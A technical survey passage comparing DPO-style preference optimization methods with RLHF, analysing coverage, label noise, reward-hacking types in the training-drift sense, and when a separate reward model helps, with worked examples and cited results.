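χPO held up far better under long training and weak regularization. At their best settings, however, the two methods were within the margin of error. In a run of two passes, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while χPO kept improving before leveling off.

The comparison favors χPO because only χPO had extra parameters tuned at each β, and because the same β means a stronger total penalty for χPO than for DPO. χPO's KL divergence was also much lower, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the chi-squared penalty from that of staying closer to the reference model.

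Most of the runs also appear to have used a weaker penalty than the one in the theory. For stability, Huang and colleagues replaced z in the loss with z^α and tried α = 1/4 and α = 1. Judging by their list of settings, five of the six rows used 1/4, which corresponds to a penalty between KL and chi-squared. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit on a response's growth would then be about 21⁴, or 194,000, compared with 21 for the chi-squared version and 485 million for KL alone. The results support penalizing large growth factors more heavily, but they provide little evidence about the specific advantages of chi-squared.

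### Coverage and the shape of the loss

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) reaches a related conclusion without deriving the loss from RLHF. It treats training as ordinary loss minimization and bounds how far the trained model can be from an ideal model that minimizes the expected loss on every pair. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, that ideal model is the RLHF optimum. The bound is looser when the data cover the ideal model's outputs poorly. It is also looser when the loss is flat, because a nearly minimal loss then constrains the model's probabilities less.

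The theorem requires good coverage only for the ideal model, but it also assumes that every model under consideration keeps its log-probabilities within a fixed range. This assumption already limits how much any response's probability can grow, so the theorem is not purely a single-policy guarantee for DPO. The guarantee for DPO also weakens exponentially as the range widens.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on TL;DR with either the logistic loss of DPO or the squared loss of IPO, trying three values of β for each. Summary quality peaked at around 2,000 steps under both losses, then collapsed under DPO but stayed at its peak under IPO. By the end, the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses differed by an average of 73 under DPO and 4.7 under IPO. The curvature of the loss at those points was about 0.0007 for DPO and 2 for IPO.

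All the runs used the same data, so missing information alone cannot explain why only DPO collapsed. This result fits Huang and colleagues' view that the algorithm matters. It is weaker evidence that curvature caused the collapse, because a widening margin also flattens the logistic loss. Agarwal and colleagues also name limited coverage as a main obstacle, but they did not vary it.

DPO's difference of 73 also far exceeds what the KL-regularized objective would allow for moderate rewards. With that run's β of 0.1, rewards between 0 and 1 would limit the difference to 10. The collapse is therefore better evidence that DPO fails to enforce its objective than that the objective is too weak. Testing directly whether the objective is too weak would require enforcing KL and chi-squared penalties on the model's own samples, with the same imperfect reward model.

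### When staying close does not make rewards reliable

A large β may not make a model's rewards more reliable if later training changes the prompts. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at β values of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, then continued with reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems. The rewards came from three small reward models, also trained on UltraFeedback, whose disagreement served as a measure of uncertainty.

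The high-β model's responses were closer on average to the reward models' training data than the low-β model's, at a distance of about 0.163 versus 0.175. Yet disagreement rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that conservative offline training can make later reward hacking worse.

Distance from the average training example is a poor substitute for the coverage coefficient, because a response can be near that average and still be unlike anything in the data. The switch from general requests to math problems also changes the prompts, and a penalty for moving away from the reference model does not address poor coverage of prompts.

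The evidence for the paradox is thin. It comes from three β values and one model family, and β also scales the penalty in the reinforcement learning phase. Sahoo and colleagues measured distance just after DPO but disagreement later, during reinforcement learning. They suggest that a high β narrows the range of responses, but the models' entropy, a measure of that range, was almost the same at all three settings. Their proof also implies that entropy should rise with β or stay the same.

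## Two kinds of reward hacking from thinly covered responses

χPO guards against overrating a rare response, but the opposite error matters too when the compared responses do not come from the reference model. A good response that the model already gives often may be nearly absent from the dataset, and its few labels may be wrong. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, treat these as two kinds of reward hacking. In Type I, a poor response with few labels wins by chance, and training promotes it. In Type II, a good response with few labels loses by chance, and training suppresses it, which damages a model that was already good.

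Wrong labels of this sort are common. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose true reward is 1 lower than its rival's wins a single comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. With a smaller gap, the worse response wins more often, but choosing it loses less reward. The average loss in reward from trusting one label is the gap multiplied by the chance that the label is wrong. This loss is 0.19 for a gap of 0.5, 0.27 for a gap of 1 and 0.14 for a gap of 3, so it is largest for moderate gaps.

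### One wrong label, two outcomes

Both of Rashidinejad and Tian's proofs use problems with three possible responses, and a single problem of this kind can show both failures. Suppose the responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ have true rewards of 1, ½ and 0. The model has one logit per response, and each logit must stay between 0 and 1, so no response can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as another. The initial logits are 1, 1 and 0.

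We train this model with DPO at β = 0.1 on n comparisons, where n is large. Each comparison has a 1/n chance of being between y₁ and y₃. The other comparisons are all between y₁ and y₂ in one dataset and all between y₂ and y₃ in a second. The table shows the results when y₁ and y₃ are compared exactly once and the other labels are typical.

| Most comparisons | Winner of the rare comparison | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Expected true reward |
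|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | – | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.63 |
| y₁ against y₂ | y₁ | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.68 |
| y₁ against y₂ | y₃ (Type I) | 42% | 16% | 42% | 0.50 |
| y₂ against y₃ | y₁ | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.63 |
| y₂ against y₃ | y₃ (Type II) | 21% | 58% | 21% | 0.50 |

Both datasets contain the same wrong label, "y₃ beats y₁", but it has different effects. In the first dataset, many comparisons with y₂ constrain y₁'s logit, while y₃ appears only in its one lucky win, so y₃'s logit rises to the maximum. In the second dataset, many comparisons constrain y₃'s logit, while y₁ appears only in its one unlucky loss, so y₁'s logit falls to the minimum.

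Since y₂ has a reward of exactly ½, the expected reward can exceed ½ only if y₁ is more likely than y₃. That is impossible once y₃ has the highest logit allowed or y₁ the lowest, however the other labels turn out. Type I reward hacking lowers the expected reward by 0.18 compared with the best model that the logit limits allow, and Type II lowers it by 0.13 compared with the initial model.

The rare pair appears exactly once in n comparisons with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/e, or about 37%. The worse response then wins with probability 1/(1 + e), so the probability of both is at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%. Rashidinejad and Tian's Proposition 1 gives a loss above 0.15 from Type I reward hacking with at least this probability, and their Proposition 2 gives a loss above 0.1 from Type II with the same minimum probability.

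### Which objectives fail, and at which β

In the example, DPO fails at every β, because its loss always falls as the winner's margin grows. IPO and SLiC have finite targets, so whether they fail depends on β. On the original paper's scale, IPO's target is an increase of 1/(2β) in the log-odds of y₃ against y₁. The initial log-odds are −1, so IPO leaves y₃ at least as likely as y₁ whenever β is ½ or less. SLiC does the same whenever β is 1 or less. Developers usually choose values far below these limits.

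Rashidinejad and Tian prove that many objectives suffer from both types, but they name DPO with an added fine-tuning term only in the Type II proposition. This term rewards the model for giving the chosen responses a high probability. The example suggests why it might help with one type and not the other. If n is 1,000, y₃ is the chosen response in one of the first dataset's 1,000 comparisons, so the fine-tuning term pulls its probability towards 0.1% and easily outweighs that one label. In the second dataset, y₁ is never the chosen response, so the term pushes its probability down further.

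### How serious a 10% chance is

In the example, the rare pair's share of the comparisons shrinks as the dataset grows, so the pair stays thinly covered. If its share were fixed, more data would help. At 1%, a dataset of 1,000 comparisons would contain about ten of the pair, and the worse response would win six or more of those ten only 3% of the time. The propositions are about datasets that always have some thinly covered responses, which is realistic for language models because a larger dataset usually has more prompts rather than more labels per response.

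A 10% failure rate on each prompt also does little harm on average. Over 1,000 unrelated prompts like the Type II example, about 100 would go wrong and lose 0.13 in reward each. This would lower the average reward by about 0.013, far less than the collapse in the Pythia runs.

Type I gets worse when a prompt has many poor responses, because only one of them needs to win a comparison by chance. If 20 poor responses are each compared once with a response whose true reward is higher by 1, the chance that at least one of them wins is 99.8%. Shared parameters could make either type more or less serious, because they let errors on similar prompts cancel but also let a wrong label affect responses to other prompts.

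### The two distribution shifts

Rashidinejad and Tian trace Type I to a mismatch between the trained model and the data distribution. In the example with n = 1,000, y₃ makes up about one in 2,000 sampled responses, but the trained model gives it 42% of the time. They trace Type II to a mismatch between the initial model and the data distribution. In that case, y₁ makes up one in 2,000 sampled responses, but the initial model already gives it 42% of the time.

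Drawing the compared responses from the initial model removes the Type II mismatch, since the responses it often writes then appear often in the data, but the Type I mismatch remains because training can still move the model towards responses that are rare in the data. Datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of other models, can have both mismatches.

In practice, a long response hardly ever appears twice, so coverage has to refer to kinds of responses that a network treats alike, such as careful derivations or blunt refusals. The three-response problems leave out this grouping, and the need for it makes thin coverage hard to measure in a real dataset.

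### Why staying close does not prevent Type I

In the Type I example, the trained model's KL divergence from the initial model is only 0.27. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.027, while the loss compared with the best model is 0.18. Limiting how much each response's probability can grow does not help either, because the probability of y₃ grows by a factor of 2.7, well within the factor of 11 that χPO would allow at this β with rewards between 0 and 1.

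A penalty on distance treats a response with one label like a response with a thousand. So does the DPO loss. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that makes this easy to see. Let π_w(y) be the frequency of response y among the chosen responses and π_l(y) its frequency among the rejected ones. If the dataset pairs chosen and rejected responses independently, the DPO loss is lowest when

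π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × ( π_w(y) / π_l(y) )^(1/β)

A response that wins two comparisons and loses one has a win-to-loss ratio of 2. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies its probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before rescaling. If one of those wins had been a loss, the formula would have divided the probability by 1,024, so one vote changes the result by a factor of about a million. A response with 2,000 wins and 1,000 losses also gets a factor of 1,024, although its record is far more reliable.

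A larger β shrinks these factors for both responses, but the learner needs to discount only the response with three labels. β does not depend on how many labels a response has, so it cannot be used to discount one and not the other.

### Why pessimism does not prevent Type II

Pessimism discounts responses with little evidence, which is the right correction for y₃ in the Type I example. In the Type II example, the response with little evidence is the best one, so pessimism and the unlucky label both make the policy less likely to choose it.

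A fine-tuning term can do damage even when the label is right. Suppose y₁ wins its one comparison in the second dataset. Ordinary DPO leaves the model unchanged, with an expected reward of 0.63. Adding a fine-tuning term lowers the probability of y₁ unless the term's weight is tiny, because the model produces y₁ 42% of the time but it is the chosen response only once in 1,000 comparisons. The expected reward is then at most 0.50.

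This does not contradict the single-policy guarantees for pessimistic methods, because the data do not cover this initial model. The model's coverage coefficient, measured against the data distribution, is about 360, whereas it would be 1 if the data came from the model itself.

Where the data are thin, preventing Type I requires distrusting the labels, and preventing Type II requires trusting the initial model. These goals are compatible, since ignoring the rare comparison would prevent both failures in the example. But lowering the estimated reward of every rare response is different from ignoring its label.

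### POWER-DL as a test of the diagnosis

Rashidinejad and Tian designed a method, POWER-DL, with a separate part for each type. POWER, the part for Type I, combines a pessimistic estimate of the reward with a weighted form of entropy, which rewards the model for spreading its probability. They prove that POWER can compete with the best policy the data cover. Dynamic labels, the part for Type II, gradually replace each recorded label with a value at which the model stops learning from it.

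In a simplified version of dynamic labels, suppose the recorded label gives one response a 100% chance of winning, while the model predicts 50%. The update to the model is proportional to the difference, 0.5. Each step also moves the label a tenth of the way towards the prediction. If the pair is rare, the prediction hardly changes, so the difference shrinks to 0.06 after 20 steps. The model learns the preference in a common pair before the label has moved far. Most pairs in a real dataset appear only once per pass, so any advantage from frequency must come from groups of similar pairs.

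Rashidinejad and Tian compared POWER-DL with DPO and other methods on base and instruction-tuned models, using the HelpSteer2 and Zephyr training recipes. POWER-DL beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard, both general chat benchmarks.

The mathematics scores bear more directly on Type II, because they can show whether preference training damages a skill that the model already has. These are the scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, for the base model trained on HelpSteer2:

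| Model | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 37.1 |
| DPO | 32.5 |
| POWER-DL | 36.5 |
| IPO | 43.8 |

DPO lost 4.6 points and POWER-DL lost only 0.6, as the diagnosis predicts. But IPO gained 6.7 points without special protection for thinly covered responses. Either chance labels were not the main reason for DPO's loss, or IPO's finite target limited their effect enough. The Zephyr results for base models don't show which explanation is right, because the published scores for POWER-DL and a rival method, ROPO, are identical in every column, which is probably a copying error.

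Better benchmark scores could also have other explanations. POWER adds a term that raises the likelihood of chosen responses, and it weights responses by length. Either change could improve a model even if every label were correct. Dynamic labels limit the margin on all pairs, including those with plenty of evidence, so they also address the problem of near-certain preferences.

Another difficulty is that the labels for the instruction-tuned models came from a reward model's scores, not from individual human votes. Scoring the same two responses again would give the same winner, so there is no unlucky vote to correct. The scores can still be wrong, but repeating the comparison would not reveal the error. Any improvement in these settings is therefore weak evidence about labels decided by chance.

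A direct test would keep the method fixed and vary the label noise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) came close, although it used separate reward models and did no preference training of the language model. One reward model stood in for true quality and supplied the labels. Other reward models, trained on those labels, selected responses from a pool of 12,600 for each of 800 prompts. Selecting more aggressively could lower true quality even when every label was correct. The decline was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. If offline objectives behave similarly, noisy labels make overoptimization worse but are not necessary for it.

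### When the best responses are missing

A good response may have no labels at all. In the Type II example, this happens to y₁ 37% of the time, leaving it at 42%. One wrong label is therefore worse than no label, but without labels the model can't learn that y₁ should be higher.

Pan and colleagues state a stronger result in Theorem 4.1, that a DPO step does not change the probability of a high-reward response that never appears in the data. Their proof updates each response's log-ratio separately and omits the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier free-logit example, rescaling alone raised an unseen response's probability from 30% to 36%. The theorem also does not account for shared parameters, which in Song and colleagues' example led DPO to a best response that was not in the data. Still, no label directly favors the missing response, so any increase in its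 probability is a side effect.

Experiments by Pan and colleagues show how much good responses matter. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on different pairings. They set β to 0.1 and averaged each score over three runs.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) | GSM8K |
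|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Third best | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Fourth best | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Replacing the best chosen response with the fourth best lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected response with the second best lowered it by only 2.9. A weaker chosen response also narrows the gap within each pair, so Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen response and the size of the gap separately. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same, whereas a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

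*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives more weight to the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. Across 21 datasets, a larger gap strongly predicted better results, up to a plateau. DPO also improved the model when the chosen responses came from models no stronger than the one being trained. These findings are compatible if a dataset needs some minimum gap, beyond which the quality of the chosen responses matters more. Even the weakest pairing in Pan and colleagues' table doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score.

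So a lack of excellent responses mainly limits how much a model improves, which is a different problem from overoptimization. The one sign of actual harm comes from a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, where every pairing lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The score fell from 74.3 to 72.3 with the best chosen responses and to 66.5 with the fourth best. The labels again came from a reward model, so unlucky votes cannot explain the difference.

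Adding responses from the initial model should reduce the mismatch behind Type II. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their pairs with pairs that included such responses, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with the best chosen responses and from 25.8 to 27.7 with mediocre ones. However, the 25.8 baseline matches the run with fourth-best chosen responses, and the gain over the third-best run would be only 1.0. Their procedure also makes a sampled response the chosen response if it scores higher than the stored one, so better chosen responses could account for part of the improvement.

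### Errors that are not due to chance

Both types begin with a response that has at least one misleading label. Training can also favor responses with no labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that models optimized against a separate reward model may produce outputs that are "rare or entirely absent" in the original data. With an offline objective, an unlabeled response can gain probability through rescaling or shared features, even if every label is correct.

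Raters can also make the same mistake consistently. Suppose they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 60% of the time. The outcome is largely luck with three labels, but with 3,000 the wrong answer wins almost exactly 60% of the comparisons, and DPO at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds against the correct answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. More labels make this result more certain, and methods that rely on well-covered responses would not correct it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a related case, in which a majority label hides serious harm to a minority. Rashidinejad and Tian acknowledge that rater bias and misspecified models also cause reward hacking, but their two types cover only errors that come from having too few labels.

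## What fitting a separate reward model changes

RLHF fits its reward model to the same comparisons as DPO, with the same loss, so misleading labels would affect both methods. Under ideal conditions, the two methods produce the same language model. If a separate reward model protects against overoptimization, it must be because real training departs from those conditions.

### When DPO and RLHF give the same model

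Azar and colleagues prove that DPO has the same optimal models as fitting a reward model and then maximizing the KL-regularized objective. For any reward function r, let π_r be the model that maximizes this objective. The implicit rewards of π_r differ from r only by a constant for each prompt, so the DPO loss of π_r equals the reward-model loss of r. If r fits the comparisons as well as any reward function can, then no model has a lower DPO loss than π_r, because its implicit reward would fit better than r. The same argument works in reverse.

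The proof assumes that the best-fitting rewards are finite, that training reaches the optimum, and that the reward model can express any scores and the language model any probabilities. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the result holds even when both networks are too limited to fit the truth, provided that the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the language model can express implicitly.

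In the simplest case, DPO and fitting a separate reward model follow the same path. Suppose the reward model has one free score per response and the language model has one free logit per response. A step of gradient descent then changes the scores in the same pattern as the logits. If the reward model's learning rate is β² times DPO's, the best language model for the current scores is always the one DPO has reached. Storing the reward separately therefore doesn't by itself protect against overoptimization.

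### Reward models that stop short of the optimum

If developers trained reward models to the optimum, near-certain preferences would make the KL penalty ineffective in RLHF too. Azar and colleagues suggest that in practice regularization leaves reward models underfitted, which keeps the scores moderate and the penalty effective.

Early stopping could protect DPO in the same way, since a DPO margin gives the same preference probability as an equal difference in reward model scores. But a single DPO run determines both how closely the model fits the labels and how far it moves from the reference model. In RLHF, developers can stop training the reward model when its loss on held-out comparisons is lowest, and choose β afterwards.

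Azar and colleagues did not test this explanation by comparing DPO with RLHF. Reward models also do not always get less training than DPO models. In an experiment by Fisch and colleagues, the reward models went through the data about 6.4 times and the DPO models about 5.3 times. Fisch and colleagues also point out that a reward model's scores are always finite, which rules out a probability of exactly zero. This is a weak safeguard, because if two responses start out equally likely, a score difference of 50 still gives the higher-scoring one 99.995% of their combined probability at β = 5.

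### Does DPO allow models that RLHF rules out?

Xu and colleagues argue that DPO has more bad solutions than RLHF. In Theorem 4.1, they prove that every model RLHF could produce from a reward function that best fits the comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some models that minimize the DPO loss could not be produced this way. For the second part, they give the example described earlier, in which DPO moves 90% of the probability to a response that the reference model never produces.

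The second part depends on that zero. If the reference model gives every response a positive probability, any model that also does so is the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward. Suppose the reference model is uniform over three responses, y₁ and y₂ have each beaten the other once, and β = 0.1. Probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90% minimize DPO's loss. A reward model that gives y₁ and y₂ equal scores and y₃ a score 0.29 higher also fits the data perfectly, and reinforcement learning on those scores would produce the same probabilities. Neither comparison includes y₃, so the data don't constrain its score or its probability.

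In an experiment with eight prompts, Xu and colleagues found that the separate reward model also gave high scores to some responses outside the data. PPO still kept the probability of those responses low, which they attribute to the KL penalty on the model's own outputs. If they are right, the penalty prevented overoptimization here, not the reward model. A KL penalty can correct such scoring errors only when they are small compared with β times the log-ratio needed to exploit them, so PPO would not keep these probabilities low with every reward model.

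They also compared the methods on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Iterative DPO samples new responses from the model in each round, labels them with a learned reward model and trains on the resulting pairs. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

| Starting model | Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
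|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on general instructions | None | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions | DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions | PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Also fine-tuned on safe responses | DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also fine-tuned on safe responses | Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| Also fine-tuned on safe responses | PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

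DPO made the first model less helpful, while PPO improved both its helpfulness and its safety. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness, even though it also used a reward model and fresh samples. One possible reason is that it uses the reward model's scores only to pick the better of two responses, and discards how much better that response was. On Anthropic's dialogue data, iterative DPO closed more of the gap between DPO and PPO. The average scores from a reward model not used in training were 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO.

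The largest differences were in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% before preference training, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO. But PPO's reward came from running the programs on test cases, so these results aren't evidence about learned reward models. PPO also needed careful tuning. With small batches and no other adjustments, it lowered the same model's success rate on the easiest problems of another benchmark, APPS, from 38.6% to 18.0%.

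### When the language model cannot express the true reward

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it may be unable to represent the best policy. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO can then make a model worse, even with unlimited comparisons, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and perfect optimization. They show that DPO finds the implicit reward, among those the model can express, whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. Closeness is weighted by how often each pair appears in the data, so the reward DPO finds depends on which pairs annotators compared.

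Their simplest example has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes y₁ more likely but makes y₂, the best response, less likely.

The margin of y₁ over y₃ is βθ, and their true reward difference is 1. If nearly all comparisons are between these two, the DPO loss is lowest near θ = 1/β. The labels correctly favor y₁ over y₃, but the model can fit this preference only by lowering the probability of y₂. The table shows the result at β = 1 and the results of other training methods.

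| Training | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between y₁ and y₃ | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, pairs sampled from the model as it trains | 11% | 63% | 26% | 2.36 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

The failure requires an unbalanced dataset. If the other two pairs are equally common, comparisons between y₁ and y₃ must make up more than about 65% of the data before DPO lowers the average reward. When the compared responses come from the reference model, all three pairs are equally common and DPO improves the model.

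RLHF does better in this example only if its reward model is more flexible than its language model. Suppose the reward model had a single parameter α and scored y₁, y₂ and y₃ as α, −α and 0. Training it on the lopsided data would give α = 1, and reinforcement learning would then produce the same bad model as DPO. A reward model that could score each response independently would avoid this, but it would need enough of the rare comparisons to score y₂ highest.

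Fresh samples provide most of the improvement without a reward model, as the fourth row shows, but they need new labels. But Shi and colleagues prove that on some problems, RLHF with an accurate reward beats DPO even when DPO uses a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective.

In the lopsided case, true quality falls from the first step while the loss improves. The example therefore does not reproduce the win-rate curves of the Pythia models, which rise before they fall. Limited capacity could explain why the smallest Pythia models deteriorated soonest, but so could other factors, such as their greater reliance on length.

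Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty steers these numbers towards the part of the reward that does not affect the best policy the model can represent. In the example, the true rewards (2, 3, 1) split into (−½, ½, 0), which the model can approximately express, and (2½, 2½, 1), which the added numbers account for. When β is large, AuxDPO gives nearly the same θ as RLHF.

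Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's improvement is large, but its extra numbers can also absorb part of every label, so training may simply have changed the language model less. The comparison did not include RLHF, so it does not show whether AuxDPO succeeded by imitating RLHF.

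### Which network has the harder task

Shi and colleagues argue that even with billions of parameters, a language model has a harder function to learn than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas a language model has to assign a probability to each token before the rest of the response is written. The right probability therefore depends on every way the reference model might continue.

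Suppose that after token A, the reference model writes an excellent answer with reward 1 in 10% of cases and a worthless one with reward 0 otherwise. After token B, it always writes a decent answer with reward 0.5. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by about 15, because it can then make the excellent answer much more likely. At β = 1, it multiplies them by about 0.7. Changing β changes the preference between the two tokens that the language model has to learn, but not the reward model's task.

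This can also make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model trained with a method that searches for such sparse rewards has a squared error that shrinks in proportion to k log d / n for n comparisons, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n. If the reward uses 50 of 1,000 features, a share close to what they cite for real reward models, these rates differ by roughly a factor of three, ignoring constants. Ordinary reward-model training does not search for sparse rewards. The error bound for a more practical method shrinks only with the square root of n, and it is looser than DPO's when n is large enough for the proof of the lower limit on DPO's error to hold.

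Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, also find that DPO is more sensitive to β. For models that are linear in their features, one part of RLHF's error is proportional to √(d_R/n), where d_R is the number of reward features and n is the number of comparisons. The corresponding part for DPO is proportional to d_P/(βn), where d_P is the number of policy features. With 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features and 100,000 comparisons, these are about 0.03 for RLHF and 1 for DPO at β = 0.1, again ignoring constants. Dividing β by ten multiplies DPO's term by ten and leaves RLHF's unchanged. This agrees with DPO's poor results at small β, although the theory assumes much simpler models.

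A separate reward model can also be the weaker of the two networks. Nika and colleagues consider a true reward that the reward model can match only to within ε, while the language model can still represent the best policy. RLHF then keeps an error of up to 2ε however much data it has, whereas DPO's error can continue to shrink if β falls at a suitable rate. Shi and colleagues summarize the possibilities for unlimited data:

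| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can express the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Language model cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either may be better |

They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, treating another reward model as the true reward. RLHF did better when they froze half of the language model's layers, and DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model. They used an online version of DPO in both cases, so a lack of fresh samples cannot explain why DPO did worse in the first. However, RLHF in that case used the true reward itself, which no developer has.

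### Training on a reward model's scores without sampling

Reward distillation offers a way to separate the effect of the reward model from that of sampling. Fisch and colleagues first fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model on stored pairs with the loss

( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − [ difference in implicit reward between y₁ and y₂ ] )²

where r is the reward model's score. Training never samples from the language model, so any benefit over DPO must come from the reward model or the change of loss. If the pairs cover every possible response, the loss is lowest at the RLHF optimum.

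Distillation gives every pair a finite target, as IPO does. IPO is the special case in which the chosen response always scores 1 more than the rejected one, while a reward model can give different targets to clear and doubtful preferences. In the earlier example with concise and detailed answers, a reward model that learned a single preference for conciseness would set the same target for all 100 pairs, and distillation would train the policy to favor the concise answer even in the 20 pairs whose labels favored the detailed one.

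The reward model's targets are also consistent with one another, because differences between scores add up. Suppose y₃ beats y₂ and y₂ beats y₁. IPO sets the same target gap for both pairs, so y₃ ends up above y₁ by twice the target. If annotators then confirm that y₃ beats y₁, IPO sets the same target for that pair too, and this extra evidence for y₃ shrinks its lead over y₁ to 4/3 of the target.

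Distillation does not help with responses outside the stored pairs, because its loss, like DPO's, depends only on differences between log-ratios. The reward model can score additional unlabeled responses, so the method could use them, but Fisch and colleagues reused the preference data in their experiments.

The main experiment tested robustness to a misleading feature, summary length. Fisch and colleagues relabeled the TL;DR summaries with a reward model that stood in for true quality, then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Distillation beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less, and it also did best when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time. A version of DPO with an added forward KL penalty but no reward model did not match distillation, so extra regularization alone probably does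 not explain the gain.

An ensemble of five reward models did even better when shorter summaries were usually preferred. But Fisch and colleagues had chosen a different length bias for each model's training data, so the improvement depended on knowing in advance which feature was misleading.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, distillation from a single reward model had no advantage over DPO, winning 48.2% of direct comparisons and losing 48.2%. The summarization experiment compared each method at the β and checkpoint that performed best on validation data. This compares peak performance fairly but hides any decline after the peak. The results show that a reward model can correct some misleading labels, but they don't show that it stops overoptimization.

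### What the reward model adds and what sampling adds

A separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization in RLHF, and RLHF does not always beat DPO. Shi and colleagues cite the original DPO paper, where DPO beat PPO, and suggest that PPO did worse because its reward model was weak.

A separate reward model offers some protection even without sampling from the language model. Developers can limit its scores, which keeps the KL divergence of the optimal policy finite, and can stop training it without stopping the language model's training. It can also average out conflicting labels on similar pairs, and it often generalizes better than an implicit reward to responses with new wording. Distillation preserves most of these benefits.

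A KL penalty can act on the responses that the model has begun to produce only if they are sampled. This does not require a separate reward model, and HyPO adds such a penalty to DPO without one. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, sampling also corrects lopsided data if someone labels the new pairs.

A reward model can label responses sampled from the policy without asking people to judge each one, which is the main reason to combine it with sampling. Training can then make a bad response less common, but only if the reward model gives it a low score. If the reward model overrates the response, reinforcement learning will make it more common, and only the KL penalty will limit the damage until people judge the new outputs.
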